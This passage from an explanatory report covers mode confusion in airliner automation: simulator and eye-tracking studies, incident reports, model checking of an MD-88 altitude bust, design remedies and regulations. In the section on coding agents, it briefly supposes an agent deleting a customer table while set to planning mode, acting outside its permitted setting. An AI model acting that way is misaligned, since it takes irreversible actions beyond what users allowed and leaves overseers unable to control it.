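Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back, it pushes them forward again, so the pilot also has to disconnect the autothrottle. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

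Sixteen of the twenty pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake, and did not mention the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods divide the answers as follows:

| What the pilot understood | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Did not understand how the autothrottle controls thrust during takeoff | 13 (65%) |
| Understood it, but did not apply the knowledge | 3 (15%) |
| Disconnected the autothrottle | 4 (20%), one of them without knowing why it mattered |

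The three pilots in the middle row had inert knowledge, meaning that they did not recall what they knew about the autothrottle when they thought about abandoning a takeoff. An ordinary written test would not reveal this problem, because a question about the autothrottle gives the pilot a reminder that is missing in the cockpit. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots need to learn such facts together with the situations in which they will use them.

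The pilots only described how they would abandon a takeoff. In a real abandoned takeoff, a pilot might feel the levers moving and hold them back, as two of the pilots said they would. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not understand the autothrottle has no reason to expect the levers to move. The 65% is the share of pilots who misunderstood one mode at one point in a flight, not the share of takeoffs on which pilots lose track of the mode.

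The pilots also had trouble with other questions and tasks that involved modes:

| Question or task | Pilots who got it right |
|---|---|
| Name the two main autothrottle labels that appear during the takeoff run | 5 of 20 |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| Say what the automation does if a climb in vertical speed mode is too steep | 9 of 20 |
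| Name all three ways to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 of 20 |
| Set a lower altitude before engaging approach mode | 12 of 20 |

A crew might need to leave approach mode quickly, for example if a controller tells them to turn away from another aircraft. Fourteen pilots suggested at least one method of leaving it that would not have worked. Six of them would have pressed the approach button again, which is a reasonable guess because many buttons turn a function off when pressed a second time.

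### What the pilots did

The last row of the table comes from the pilots' actions. Eight of them engaged approach mode with the old altitude still set on the control panel and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Five of the eight were experienced on the 737-300.

Experience helped more with another error, in which pilots entered a new target but did not activate a mode to fly to it. This happened 11 times in the 20 flights. Five of the six trainees made nine of these errors, and two experienced pilots made one each. Ten of the 11 involved VNAV or its counterpart LNAV, which follows the route over the ground. Pilots type the targets for these modes on a keyboard but engage the modes with buttons on the control panel, and Sarter and Woods suggested that this separation may make the second step easier to forget.

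Some of the pilots also took several minutes to notice that they had lost the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway, even though they were looking straight at the display that showed this. The only sign was that some markers had disappeared, and a missing marker is harder to notice than a new one.

These are real errors, but Sarter and Woods had built the flight around problems that pilots reported in an earlier survey. An hour of ordinary flying would contain fewer such problems. But the study probably shows the gaps in pilots' knowledge better than a survey would. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and the pilots had more trouble, and more serious trouble, than earlier surveys had suggested.

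Sarter and Woods attribute this overconfidence partly to pilots' reliance on a few familiar modes. Most flights never require the others, so a pilot can fly for years without finding out that an unfamiliar mode works differently than they assume. Training does not necessarily fill this gap. Woods and Sarter report that, according to a training manager, pilots learn some basic modes in training and pick up the rest on airline flights.

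### How often pilots look at the mode display

Eye tracking shows whether a pilot looks at the annunciator when a label changes. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, where Sarter and Christopher Wickens worked on it. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines who flew only the Boeing 747-400 in their jobs. Each flew a 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter in the second pilot's seat.

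Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the results. They report how often pilots did not look at a new label within 20 seconds:

| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the mode | 34% |
| The mode changed by itself, as the pilot could expect | 31% |
| The mode changed by itself, less expectedly | 40% |

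Sarter and Woods argued that pilots look at the annunciator when they expect a change. The table supports this only weakly, because pilots missed unexpected changes just nine percentage points more often than expected ones. If expectation were the main influence, the gap should be wider.

The 34% is still a concern, because a pilot who skips the check will not find out if they pressed the wrong button or if the automation did not accept the command. It may look like the least worrying figure because a pilot who has just pressed a button usually knows which mode it selects.

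Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a 2004 Boeing paper as saying that 30–40% of highlighted mode changes "go undetected". The figure probably comes from this experiment, because the percentages match and Mumaw co-wrote the Boeing paper. If so, "undetected" is too strong, because the eye tracker showed only that pilots had not looked within 20 seconds. They may have looked later, or known about the change without looking.

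Pilots generally spend little time looking at the annunciator. In five studies of autopilot-flown approaches that Mumaw and colleagues compiled, pilots spent an average of 11–31% of their looking time on the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude and 2–5% on the annunciator, which is 6–15 seconds of a five-minute approach.

That is roughly what Senders's work on dials would predict, because a mode label may stay the same for minutes while the attitude and speed vary constantly. Mumaw and colleagues agree that the rate of change predicts fairly well where people look, but object that it leaves out how much the information matters to the pilot's current task. A pilot who knows that the aircraft should soon change to a particular mode has a reason to look at the label then, even if it rarely changes.

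People also vary widely around the average. Mumaw and colleagues found that some pilots in the same study differed by a factor of two or more in how they divided their attention.

### Looking without reacting

The 747-400 experiment also tested what pilots did after seeing the label. During the cruise, the automation went into VNAV ALT, a mode in which the aircraft stays at its altitude when it reaches the planned start of the descent. To descend on schedule, the aircraft has to be in VNAV PTH, in which it follows the stored path.

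Only four of the twenty pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH before the descent was due to start. Nine of the others looked at the VNAV ALT label during the cruise but did nothing about it. The remaining seven either had not looked or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Making the label easier to see would probably not have solved the problem for at least nine pilots, because they needed to know, or remember, what it meant for the descent.

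On three other occasions in each flight, the researchers replaced a label with one that did not suit that phase of the flight and left it there for several minutes. The twenty pilots had 60 chances in total to notice a false label. The eye tracker recorded them looking at it on 31 of these occasions, but a pilot said that the mode was wrong on only one of the 31.

Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have looked at the label without taking it in, or read it without understanding that it was wrong. Some may also have noticed the error but, because the aircraft was flying normally, assumed that the simulator had a fault and said nothing. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so "one in 31" measures how often pilots spoke up and may understate how often they noticed.

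Eye tracking can also underestimate awareness. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people may be aware of information they have not looked at directly. For example, a pilot can learn of a mode change by hearing the copilot announce it. Mumaw and colleagues also question whether eye trackers are precise enough to determine when someone is looking at a very small area. This matters here because the annunciator is a narrow strip above other instruments.

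### Do crews announce mode changes?

Many airlines train pilots to call out each mode change, so that both pilots know about it. In 2006, Björklund and colleagues tested whether crews did this. Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles between flights. Mumaw and colleagues summarise the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mode changes in 12 flights | 521 |
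| Mode changes with usable eye-tracking data | 418 |
| Of those 418, not looked at within 20 seconds | 40% |
| Formal callouts | 146 |
| Callouts made after looking at the new label | 32 |

The crews formally announced at most about a third of the changes and mentioned another 44 in some other way. In 114 of the 146 callouts, the pilot spoke before looking at the label, presumably announcing the mode they had selected or expected. If the aircraft was in a different mode, such a callout would give the second pilot the same false belief, even though the procedure is meant to catch the mistake.

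The 40% is close to the figures for the 747-400 pilots, although it comes from crews of two working pilots rather than one pilot and an experimenter. The comparison is rough because the aircraft and routes differed, but it doesn't suggest that a normal crew checks the labels more reliably.

A crew that doesn't call out a mode change may still have noticed it. ACT ARC (2016), a committee that advises the American regulator on airline training, reports that airlines found calling out every change added to crews' workload, and that crews saw little point in announcing normal, expected changes. Observers on ordinary flights also noted that crews often missed callouts or deliberately left them out. A study that counted every missing callout as lost mode awareness would therefore greatly overstate how often crews lose track of the mode.

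### What incident reports add

Pilots in the United States can report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the source of the report about the crew that climbed to 28,500 feet by mistake. Rosenkrans quotes three reports from 2007:

- **A wet wipe.** The first officer of a DC-9 cruising at about 34,000 feet was cleaning the autopilot's control panel and knocked it from altitude hold into a climb mode. Light turbulence hid the slow climb. The crew noticed when an altitude alert sounded at 34,250 feet.
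- **Turbulence from another aircraft.** A Boeing 737 was turning to a heading when it hit the wake of the aircraft ahead. The automation changed to a mode that no longer aimed for the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, by which time they were about 70 degrees off course.
- **A descent with no protection.** The first officer of a Boeing 757 set 6,100 feet and chose flight level change mode, which ignores altitude limits along the approach. The aircraft was at about 9,400 feet, just short of a point it had to cross at 10,000 or above, when the captain told him to pull up.

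In the first two cases, the crews were wrong about the current mode. In the third, the crew may have known the mode but overlooked what it would do. Aviation Week's *Understanding Mode Consequences* reports that the American regulator's 2013 working group found that some pilots still did not know what could result from selecting certain modes. A count of mode problems would therefore depend on whether it included cases like the 757's.

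All three were discovered because the aircraft left its intended path and someone noticed or an alarm went off. Pilots can't report mistakes they never discover.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) collected much more evidence of this kind. It reviewed 734 incident reports submitted between 2001 and 2007, along with 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world. Its members came from the regulator, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and universities, and included Sarter and Woods.

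The group warned that these numbers do not measure how often such events occur. It had searched the incident reports for keywords related to automation, so mode problems were bound to be more common among them than among incidents in general. If, hypothetically, a third of the 734 reports described a mode error, that would be about 245 errors in seven years, but nobody would know how many similar errors pilots had not reported, or how many flights had none. The figure could also change over time just because pilots became more or less willing to write reports.

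### What observers see on ordinary flights

Observation avoids some of these problems because observers also record flights on which nothing goes wrong. In a line operations safety audit, trained observers ride in the cockpit on a sample of an airline's normal flights and record the crew's errors and how the crew handles them. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group had summary data from 9,155 such flights.

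These data can give rates for visible errors, such as selecting the wrong mode. They are less useful for measuring lost mode awareness, because an observer cannot see what the pilot believes. If a pilot selects the wrong mode and changes it ten seconds later, the pilot may have misread the label, pressed the wrong button by accident, or changed their mind. An observer is even less likely to notice a mistaken belief about the mode if the pilot has no reason to act on it. Pilots may also check the annunciator more carefully when they know someone is watching.

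The group also read more than 2,200 written accounts by observers, but only from flights on which the observer had rated the crew's use of automation as outstanding, marginal or poor. The accounts helped to explain good and bad practice, but they could not show what is typical because they left out crews rated between outstanding and marginal.

### Why missed changes do not give a rate

The Björklund study comes closest to what a rate per flight would need, because it counted every mode change. A simple formula shows what is missing:

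mode changes that mislead the pilot, per flight = changes per flight × share not looked at × share of those that leave the pilot wrong about the mode

The crews had about 43 changes per flight and did not look at 40% of them in time, which makes about 17 per flight. The study did not measure the last term. Three invented values show how much depends on it:

| Unseen changes that leave the pilot wrong | Resulting rate |
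|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost two per flight |
| 1 in 100 | One in about 6 flights |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in about 58 flights |

Even with a good estimate of the last term, the formula would omit pilots who look at the label and misunderstand it, as some of those who saw VNAV ALT did. It also treats all changes alike, although a pilot is much less likely to be wrong about a mode they have just selected than about one that engaged by itself. In a simulator experiment reported in 1995, researchers made the vertical mode change without any command from the pilot. Rosenkrans notes that 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the display showed each change as usual. That proportion is not a valid estimate for the 43 changes of a normal flight, because the crew asked for or expected most of them.

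Deciding what to count is also difficult. A pilot who has the wrong mode in mind has lost track of it, whether for three seconds or ten minutes. The French commission's estimate of one error per 100,000 flying hours covered only lasting, reported confusions between two descent modes, so it is compatible with pilots not looking at 17 mode changes on a single short flight.

Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Many breakdowns between crews and automation occur in simulator studies. Some occur on airline flights, usually with no significant consequences, and a very few contribute to accidents. Woods and Sarter attribute much of the narrowing to pilots' skill and to precautions that pilots and airlines take, such as avoiding certain modes in difficult situations. This is plausible, but breakdowns are common in simulator studies partly because researchers design the simulated flights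 to expose mistakes.

The evidence is also thin. A 2020 review of eye-tracking research on airline pilots by Mumaw and colleagues found only two studies that linked pilots' looks to particular mode changes: the 747-400 experiment and Björklund's. Together these cover 32 pilots. Their close agreement on how often pilots fail to look is somewhat reassuring, but they cannot show whether pilots of newer aircraft do better.

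### Would the figures be similar for drivers?

The figures for pilots do not apply to drivers of partly automated cars. Airline pilots train on a particular type of aircraft and have a colleague who can catch their mistakes, while many drivers have neither advantage. But cars also have fewer modes than airliners, so it is hard to guess whether drivers would lose track of the mode more or less often than pilots.

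Two kinds of mistake matter at SAE Level 2, where the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. A driver may be wrong about the current mode, thinking the car is steering when only the speed control is on. Or the driver may know what is on but misunderstand what the mode requires, believing that nobody needs to watch the road. The 757 crew apparently made this second kind of mistake about flight level change.

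A driver's behaviour alone does not show whether they are confused about the mode. Someone who looks at a phone in a Level 2 car may be confused about the system, or may know that they should be watching and take the risk. To measure mode confusion, researchers would need to ask drivers at various moments which functions are on and what they have to do themselves, then compare the answers with the car's own record. Degani's account of the highway ramp includes both his belief and the state of the cruise control, but it describes a single drive.

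### Can users of AI agents make mode errors?

The same input to a coding agent can have different effects depending on the agent's permission mode. The agent might only write a plan in one mode, ask before each action in another, and act without asking in a third. Claude Code users, for example, can approve each action or let the agent run.

Suppose a developer wants to see a plan first and types "remove the old customer table". In planning mode, the agent describes how it would remove the table. If the developer has forgotten that the agent is set to act without asking, the agent deletes it. As with Norman's text editor, the user typed what they intended, and the mode determined the effect.

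The opposite mistake wastes time. A developer who thinks the agent will work without approval may give it a long task and leave, then return to find it waiting for permission to run the first command. The pilots who entered a target without engaging a mode made a similar mistake, and wondered why the aircraft carried on as before.

An agent can also act outside the mode it is set to. If the developer correctly chose the planning mode and the agent deletes the table anyway, the developer has made no mode error. The damage is the same, but the fault is in the agent or in the software that should restrict it. A clearer label would not have prevented the deletion, because the developer already knew the mode.

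A log that records both the setting and the agent's actions can show whether the agent stayed within its setting. If it did, the next step is to find out what the user believed the setting was. If it did not, the system is at fault, whatever the user believed.

The published figures on how people supervise coding agents do not measure how often users lose track of the mode. Anthropic and Baumann et al. counted how often users interrupted an agent or objected to its work. The mode may have surprised some of those users, but others were correcting bad code or had changed their minds about the task. A low rate of interruptions would be just as hard to interpret, since a user who wrongly believes that the agent is only planning has no reason to interrupt it. A researcher would have to ask users, as with pilots, which mode they think the agent is in before it acts, and compare their answers with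 the setting.

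## Which design measures find or prevent mode errors?

Designers can look for features that cause mode errors even if they don't know how often the errors happen. They can search a description of the software for them before anyone has flown the aircraft, while changes are still fairly easy to make.

### Six features that invite confusion

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and her colleagues listed six features to search for. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, includes all six. The explanations and most of the examples in this table come from other aviation cases.

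| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same control or display can mean different things | One knob on the A320 sets either an angle or a rate of descent |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations call for different actions | The pilot must act if the aircraft is too fast, but the automation acts if it is too slow |
| Indirect mode transition | The mode changes without a direct command | The autopilot levels off at a target altitude |
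| Lack of feedback | The display omits something the operator needs | Nothing shows the altitude at which Capture began |
| Operator authority limit | The machine restricts what the operator can command | Pressing the approach button again does not cancel an approach on the 737 |
| Unintended side effect | An action also does something the operator did not want | Adjusting the climb rate cancels the level-off |

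Rodriguez, Leveson and colleagues tried the list on a flight management system loosely based on the MD-11's. They invented many of the details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. In their design, if an aircraft is descending too fast towards an altitude with a speed limit, it levels off 750 feet above that altitude and resumes the descent once it has slowed to three knots below the limit. The pilot sees a message that the speed limit has been exceeded, but the mode annunciator does not change. The researchers suggested also telling the pilot when the descent stops and resumes.

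They also compared what a pilot's guide would lead pilots to expect with what the software did, and found that the two differed on what triggers the change from cruise to an early descent. Aviation Today reports that a NASA-funded study of the real MD-11 found 289 rules for changes between vertical modes, and that the training material covered fewer than half of them.

The list includes harmless features as well as dangerous ones. For example, it includes automatic level-off, which most pilots want from an autopilot. Rodriguez and colleagues left human factors experts to decide which features mattered.

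Other researchers have turned items on the list into properties that a computer can check. Byrnes and Sturton write one property for each of four kinds of flaw and check a specification against them before anyone designs the interface. Luettgen and Carreno describe work that used mathematical proofs to find the conditions under which a design ignores the crew's inputs or changes mode indirectly. A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. According to Rosenkrans, even a partial analysis found hidden modes, ignored inputs and unintended side effects.

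### The MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

In 1995, Everett Palmer of NASA described one of the best-known automation surprises, which Rushby (2002) retells in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. It was one of five cases in which an aircraft missed its altitude in realistic two-hour simulator flights by twenty-two airline crews, who flew the DC-9 and MD-88.

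The crew were at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 on the panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the aircraft level off at the selected altitude. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to ALT CAP, the mode that flies the level-off, and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel. This switched the autopilot from ALT CAP to vertical speed mode, with nothing armed to stop the climb.

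As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." Altitude capture had in fact armed, but the autopilot had then disarmed it. The only sign of the disarming was that the label "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the annunciator. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby showed how a computer could have found the problem in advance. He described the autopilot as a state machine, using only its pitch mode and whether altitude capture was armed. He then described a simple belief that a pilot might hold: once I arm altitude capture, the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude unless I cancel it. The belief is a second state machine, and it has no ALT CAP mode. The two machines agree as long as this condition holds:

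pilot expects a level-off = altitude capture is armed, or the autopilot is in ALT CAP

A program called Murφ, from Stanford University, ran the machines together and tried every possible order of events. This kind of exhaustive search is known as model checking. It found the following sequence in a quarter of a second:

| Event | Pitch mode | Altitude capture | Pilot expects a level-off | Do they agree? |
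|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms altitude capture | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | Yes | No |

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already modelled the autopilot's software and searched it for features likely to cause mistakes. They examined their model by hand and proposed a repair, which was to keep altitude capture armed until the aircraft is holding its new altitude. When Rushby put the repair into his own model, the search found further disagreements:

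1. If the pilot presses "altitude hold" during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarms altitude capture, but the pilot still expects it to work later. Rushby changed the design so that "altitude hold" only suspends it.
2. If the pilot presses the capture button a second time during ALT CAP, the pilot expects to have cancelled the level-off, but the aircraft levels off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode.

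The search then found no more disagreements in any of the seven states the design could reach.

The last of these changes is less satisfactory than the result suggests. Ignored inputs are a known source of mode confusion, and the change passes the test because Rushby also altered the model of the pilot's beliefs to include the fact that the button does nothing in ALT CAP, which a real pilot would have to learn. Rushby chose the change for simplicity and said that the best solution was not obvious.

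Leveson and Palmer also warned that their repair might make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between modes. If altitude capture stays armed and the aircraft is close to its target, the autopilot could return to ALT CAP as soon as the pilot selects vertical speed. The pilot would no longer fly through the altitude, but might wonder why the wheel had no effect.

### Can the pilot predict what comes next?

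Rushby's method requires guessing what pilots believe. Degani and Heymann instead ask whether the machine's display, together with what pilots learn about the machine, gives them enough information to do their tasks reliably. One way to test this, as with the cruise control, is to search for two states that look the same but in which the machine responds differently to the same action. If the difference matters for the task, the display is inadequate.

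The Capture mode in their own example fails this test. Two aircraft could be climbing through 8,500 feet in Capture, both due to level off at 9,000. One entered Capture at 7,000 feet and the other, climbing more slowly, at 8,000. If both pilots dial in 7,500 feet, the first aircraft descends to 7,500, because that is above the altitude at which its Capture began, while the second keeps climbing, even though their displays look identical. A designer could display the altitude at which Capture began, or change the rule so that the knob always has the same effect. Displaying the altitude would give a busy pilot another number to read and a meaning to remember.

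Rushby's MD-88 model could not have revealed this fault, because it represents only whether the aircraft is near its target. Leaving out details keeps the search small, but the search can then miss faults that depend on those details.

### What the models assume about pilots

Rushby tested what would happen if the model pilot sometimes forgot whether altitude capture was armed. He added a light that showed whether it was armed, and had the pilot check the light before every action. With this light and the repaired autopilot, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise.

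The model treats looking and acting as a single step, but the captain of the MD-88 needed time to move his hand. In *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline of the incident, the pilot checks the annunciator and then reaches for the wheel, but the mode changes before he touches it. A tenth of a second is too short for anyone to react to a new label. Adding a light to the original autopilot would not have helped him, but changing the logic might have.

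Both methods assume that the pilot can recall the right rule and has attention to spare, and Rushby acknowledges that his approach cannot detect problems with recall or attention. His approach also tests one belief at a time, but pilots' beliefs differ. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation behaved unexpectedly. Between 19% and 86% of the explanations were complete and correct, depending on the event. An analyst could run the search with several common misunderstandings, but would first have to identify them.

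Analysts have tried to cover more of the situation in which mode errors occur. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search of model checking with a simulation of pilots and automation. *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) uses a risk analysis method that also covers organisations and interactions between a system's parts.

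None of this proves that a design is safe, because an exhaustive search of an inaccurate model can miss real problems and find ones that don't exist. Rushby was looking for faults, and said he did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88 autopilot. In his model, vertical speed mode levels off at the selected altitude if altitude capture is armed. According to Aviation Today, this mode does not level off at all on the MD-80, the family that includes the MD-88.

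### Fewer modes, or simpler ones

The most direct way to prevent mode errors is to remove modes. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and altitude, according to a 2004 Boeing paper that Rosenkrans quotes. Boeing has designed an experimental system with seven, which cover everything from taxiing to landing.

A related Boeing design gives every control on the panel one function. Some evidence suggests that controls with several functions cause trouble. On the A320, the thrust levers select a mode when the automatic thrust is on and set the engine power directly when it is off. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, pilots had to abandon a landing below 100 feet, where the automatic thrust disconnects and the levers command full power. Only one of 18 pilots did this without flying too fast for the flaps, and he did so by turning off all the automation. The study did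 not test single-function controls.

Pilots using Boeing's panel still have to choose among several behaviours, including normal, early, comfortable and emergency descents. The names match what pilots want to do, which may make the choice easier. Removing the choices altogether would remove useful modes, such as one that suits a busy approach and another that saves effort in cruise.

Honeywell tried to eliminate modes with an experimental language in which pilots build commands from words that air traffic controllers use, such as "cross", "hold" and "above". Ten pilots planned a route and changed it as new instructions arrived. This took them about half as long as it did with a modern graphical planning tool, which one pilot could not use well enough to finish. Victor Riley, who led the project, described the results in Aviation Today. He reported times and ease of use but no count of mode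 errors, so the results show that the language was easier to use than one alternative, but not that it was safer.

### Modes that users have to hold

Requiring users to hold down a control to stay in a mode can reduce mode errors. The shift key works this way, whereas caps lock stays on even after the user has forgotten about it. In 1992 Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton compared ways of changing mode in a text editor. People made fewer mode errors when they held down a foot pedal to stay in a mode than when they changed it from the keyboard. Changing the colour of the screen also reduced errors, but less than the pedal did.

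The pedal works because the effort of holding it down constantly reminds the user of the mode, wherever they are looking. But it occupies a foot and becomes tiring, so it suits modes that last for seconds. Pilots could not hold a switch for a six-hour cruise, and an autopilot is meant to spare them that kind of effort. Holding a control would also not help with modes that change by themselves, unless the control moved or pushed back when the machine changed mode.

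### Displays, sounds and alerts

Most cockpit designs rely on making the mode label more noticeable, which does not help pilots who look at it without acting on it, as some did in the 747-400 experiment.

Other displays aim to show what the aircraft will do. Researchers at the University of California at San Diego designed one that shows how thrust and the elevator, the surface that raises or lowers the nose, are together affecting speed and climb. The pilot would then need to know less about the mode to predict the aircraft's response. Hutchins's *The Integrated Mode Management Interface* likewise treats anticipating automatic changes as part of the pilot's job, along with choosing modes and understanding their consequences. These aims are sensible, but neither account gives evidence that pilots make fewer mode errors with the display. A prediction can also mislead. A line showing a level-off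 at 5,000 feet would have been correct until the MD-88's captain touched the wheel. After that, it would have helped only if it had changed at once and he had noticed.

A sound can alert someone who is looking elsewhere. Andrew Monk reported in 1986 that computer users made fewer mode errors when the keys sounded different in one of the modes. But an airliner changes mode dozens of times on a short flight, so a sound for every change would interrupt conversations, and pilots would soon stop noticing it. Designers therefore tend to save sounds for serious events, and by then it may be too late to prevent the error. In the MD-88, a voice repeated "altitude" as the aircraft levelled off 500 feet too high. The warning may have limited the consequences, but the aircraft was already in airspace that could have been assigned to another aircraft.

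### Blocking actions and asking for consent

A forcing function prevents an action until some condition is met, as when a car will not shift out of "park" unless the driver presses the brake. Rushby's autopilot similarly ignored the capture button during ALT CAP. Such a block does not depend on the pilot's attention. But it is also an operator authority limit, one of Leveson's six features, because the designer has decided that the pilot will never have a good reason to take the action.

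In the worst case, the pilot and the autopilot work against each other. In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the crew lost control during an approach. The FAA said conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot had contributed.

Under management by consent, the automation proposes a change and waits for the operator to approve it. This would turn many indirect transitions into direct ones, which could help prevent mode errors, but operators may approve a change without noticing a problem with it. In a study published in 2001, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter had airline pilots accept or reject proposed changes to their flight plan. Some changes conflicted with the pilots' goals or would not work as the pilots expected. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and accepted the change.

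An operator can consent to a proposed mode change without understanding it. A pilot who doesn't know what VNAV ALT means for the descent could approve a change to it and be no better off. Frequent requests may make matters worse. The crews in Björklund's study had about 43 mode changes per flight, so requiring consent for half of them would add more than 20 decisions to a flight of about an hour, many of them near the airport. Approval could also become routine, as it can for people who supervise coding agents.

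Some changes also cannot wait for the operator's consent. If an aircraft is about to fly too slowly, a protection function has to act while the aircraft still has enough speed. Consent makes more sense for changes that are rare, hard to reverse and leave the operator time to consider them.

### Procedures and training

Airlines can change procedures without changing the aircraft. Flight Safety Foundation (2000) tells crews to cross-check active and armed modes on the annunciator, watch the result of every target they enter, and check that the aircraft then does what they intended. This last check can reveal a problem that the mode label does not show. The American airlines' association has also advised pilots to scan the annunciator deliberately instead of only confirming their own selections, because so many modes change without pilot input.

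These procedures take time and attention, and crews do not follow them consistently. In most of the callouts that Björklund recorded, the pilot spoke before looking at the label. Such a callout reflects what the pilot expects, so it cannot catch a wrong expectation.

Training is often the only practical remedy for aircraft already in service. A joint American safety team asked manufacturers to apply guidelines against mode confusion to new types, but for existing types it asked them only to study whether changes were possible. In the meantime, airlines were to train pilots thoroughly in how the automation works. Such training could help prevent accidents like the San Francisco crash, to which inadequate training on the autothrottle contributed.

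But teaching pilots all 289 of the MD-11's rules would take a lot of time, and pilots would rarely use most of them. Some of what they learned would probably become inert knowledge, which they would not recall when they needed it.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro argues that no single remedy works for every surprise because the causes differ. Training or simpler logic is needed when pilots misunderstand how the automation works, and a better display is needed when they lack information about its current state. In the MD-88 case, the most needed remedy was a change to the logic, because the captain had almost no time to apply knowledge of the automation or read a display.

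### What rules and guidance ask for

American airworthiness rules address mode confusion. In 2006 the FAA amended section 25.1329, which covers autopilots and related systems on large aircraft, for the first time since 1964, and harmonised it with the European rule. The amended section requires the system to show the current mode, including armed modes and automatic changes, and the position of a switch does not count. Section 25.1302, added in 2013, requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously when this affects the crew's work.

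According to Rosenkrans, the FAA's advice on meeting the 2006 rule was that a change from an armed to an active mode should come with something that attracts attention, such as a box or flashing for about ten seconds. Sounds may be justified when the autopilot is having trouble holding the aircraft steady or is nearing its limits, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects. The FAA also asked manufacturers to consider past mistakes, such as pilots confusing the speed knob with the heading knob because the two knobs felt alike.

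A display could satisfy much of this advice and still leave pilots confused. The MD-88's annunciator, for example, showed ALT CAP and removed the "ALT" label. Requiring predictable behaviour is more demanding and could support the kind of analysis Rushby carried out. But a regulator still has to decide whether the behaviour must be predictable to an engineer who knows the rules or to a pilot with ordinary training.

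*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 principles for machines that work closely with people, in aviation and elsewhere. Signals should be easy to tell apart and use more than one sense, so that they do not mask each other. Displays should show current information alongside past values and what is likely to happen next. For an autopilot in Capture, that would mean showing where the manoeuvre began and where it will end.

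*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from standards, regulations and research. It starts from a NASA standard that treats reporting the automation's status and announcing a mode change as separate requirements. The distinction is useful because a label that is always visible reports the status but does not necessarily alert people when the mode changes. The taxonomy also separates information that keeps people aware of the situation from information that needs a response. A designer could use this second distinction to decide which mode changes need a sound and which need only a label.

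Both works are more useful as reminders of what to consider than as evidence of what prevents errors. Jalaeian and colleagues revised their principles after 21 practitioners had used them to evaluate designs, and Mavridou and colleagues found that their categories fitted 412 of another 448 requirements. Neither exercise measured whether people using the resulting machines lost track of the mode less often.
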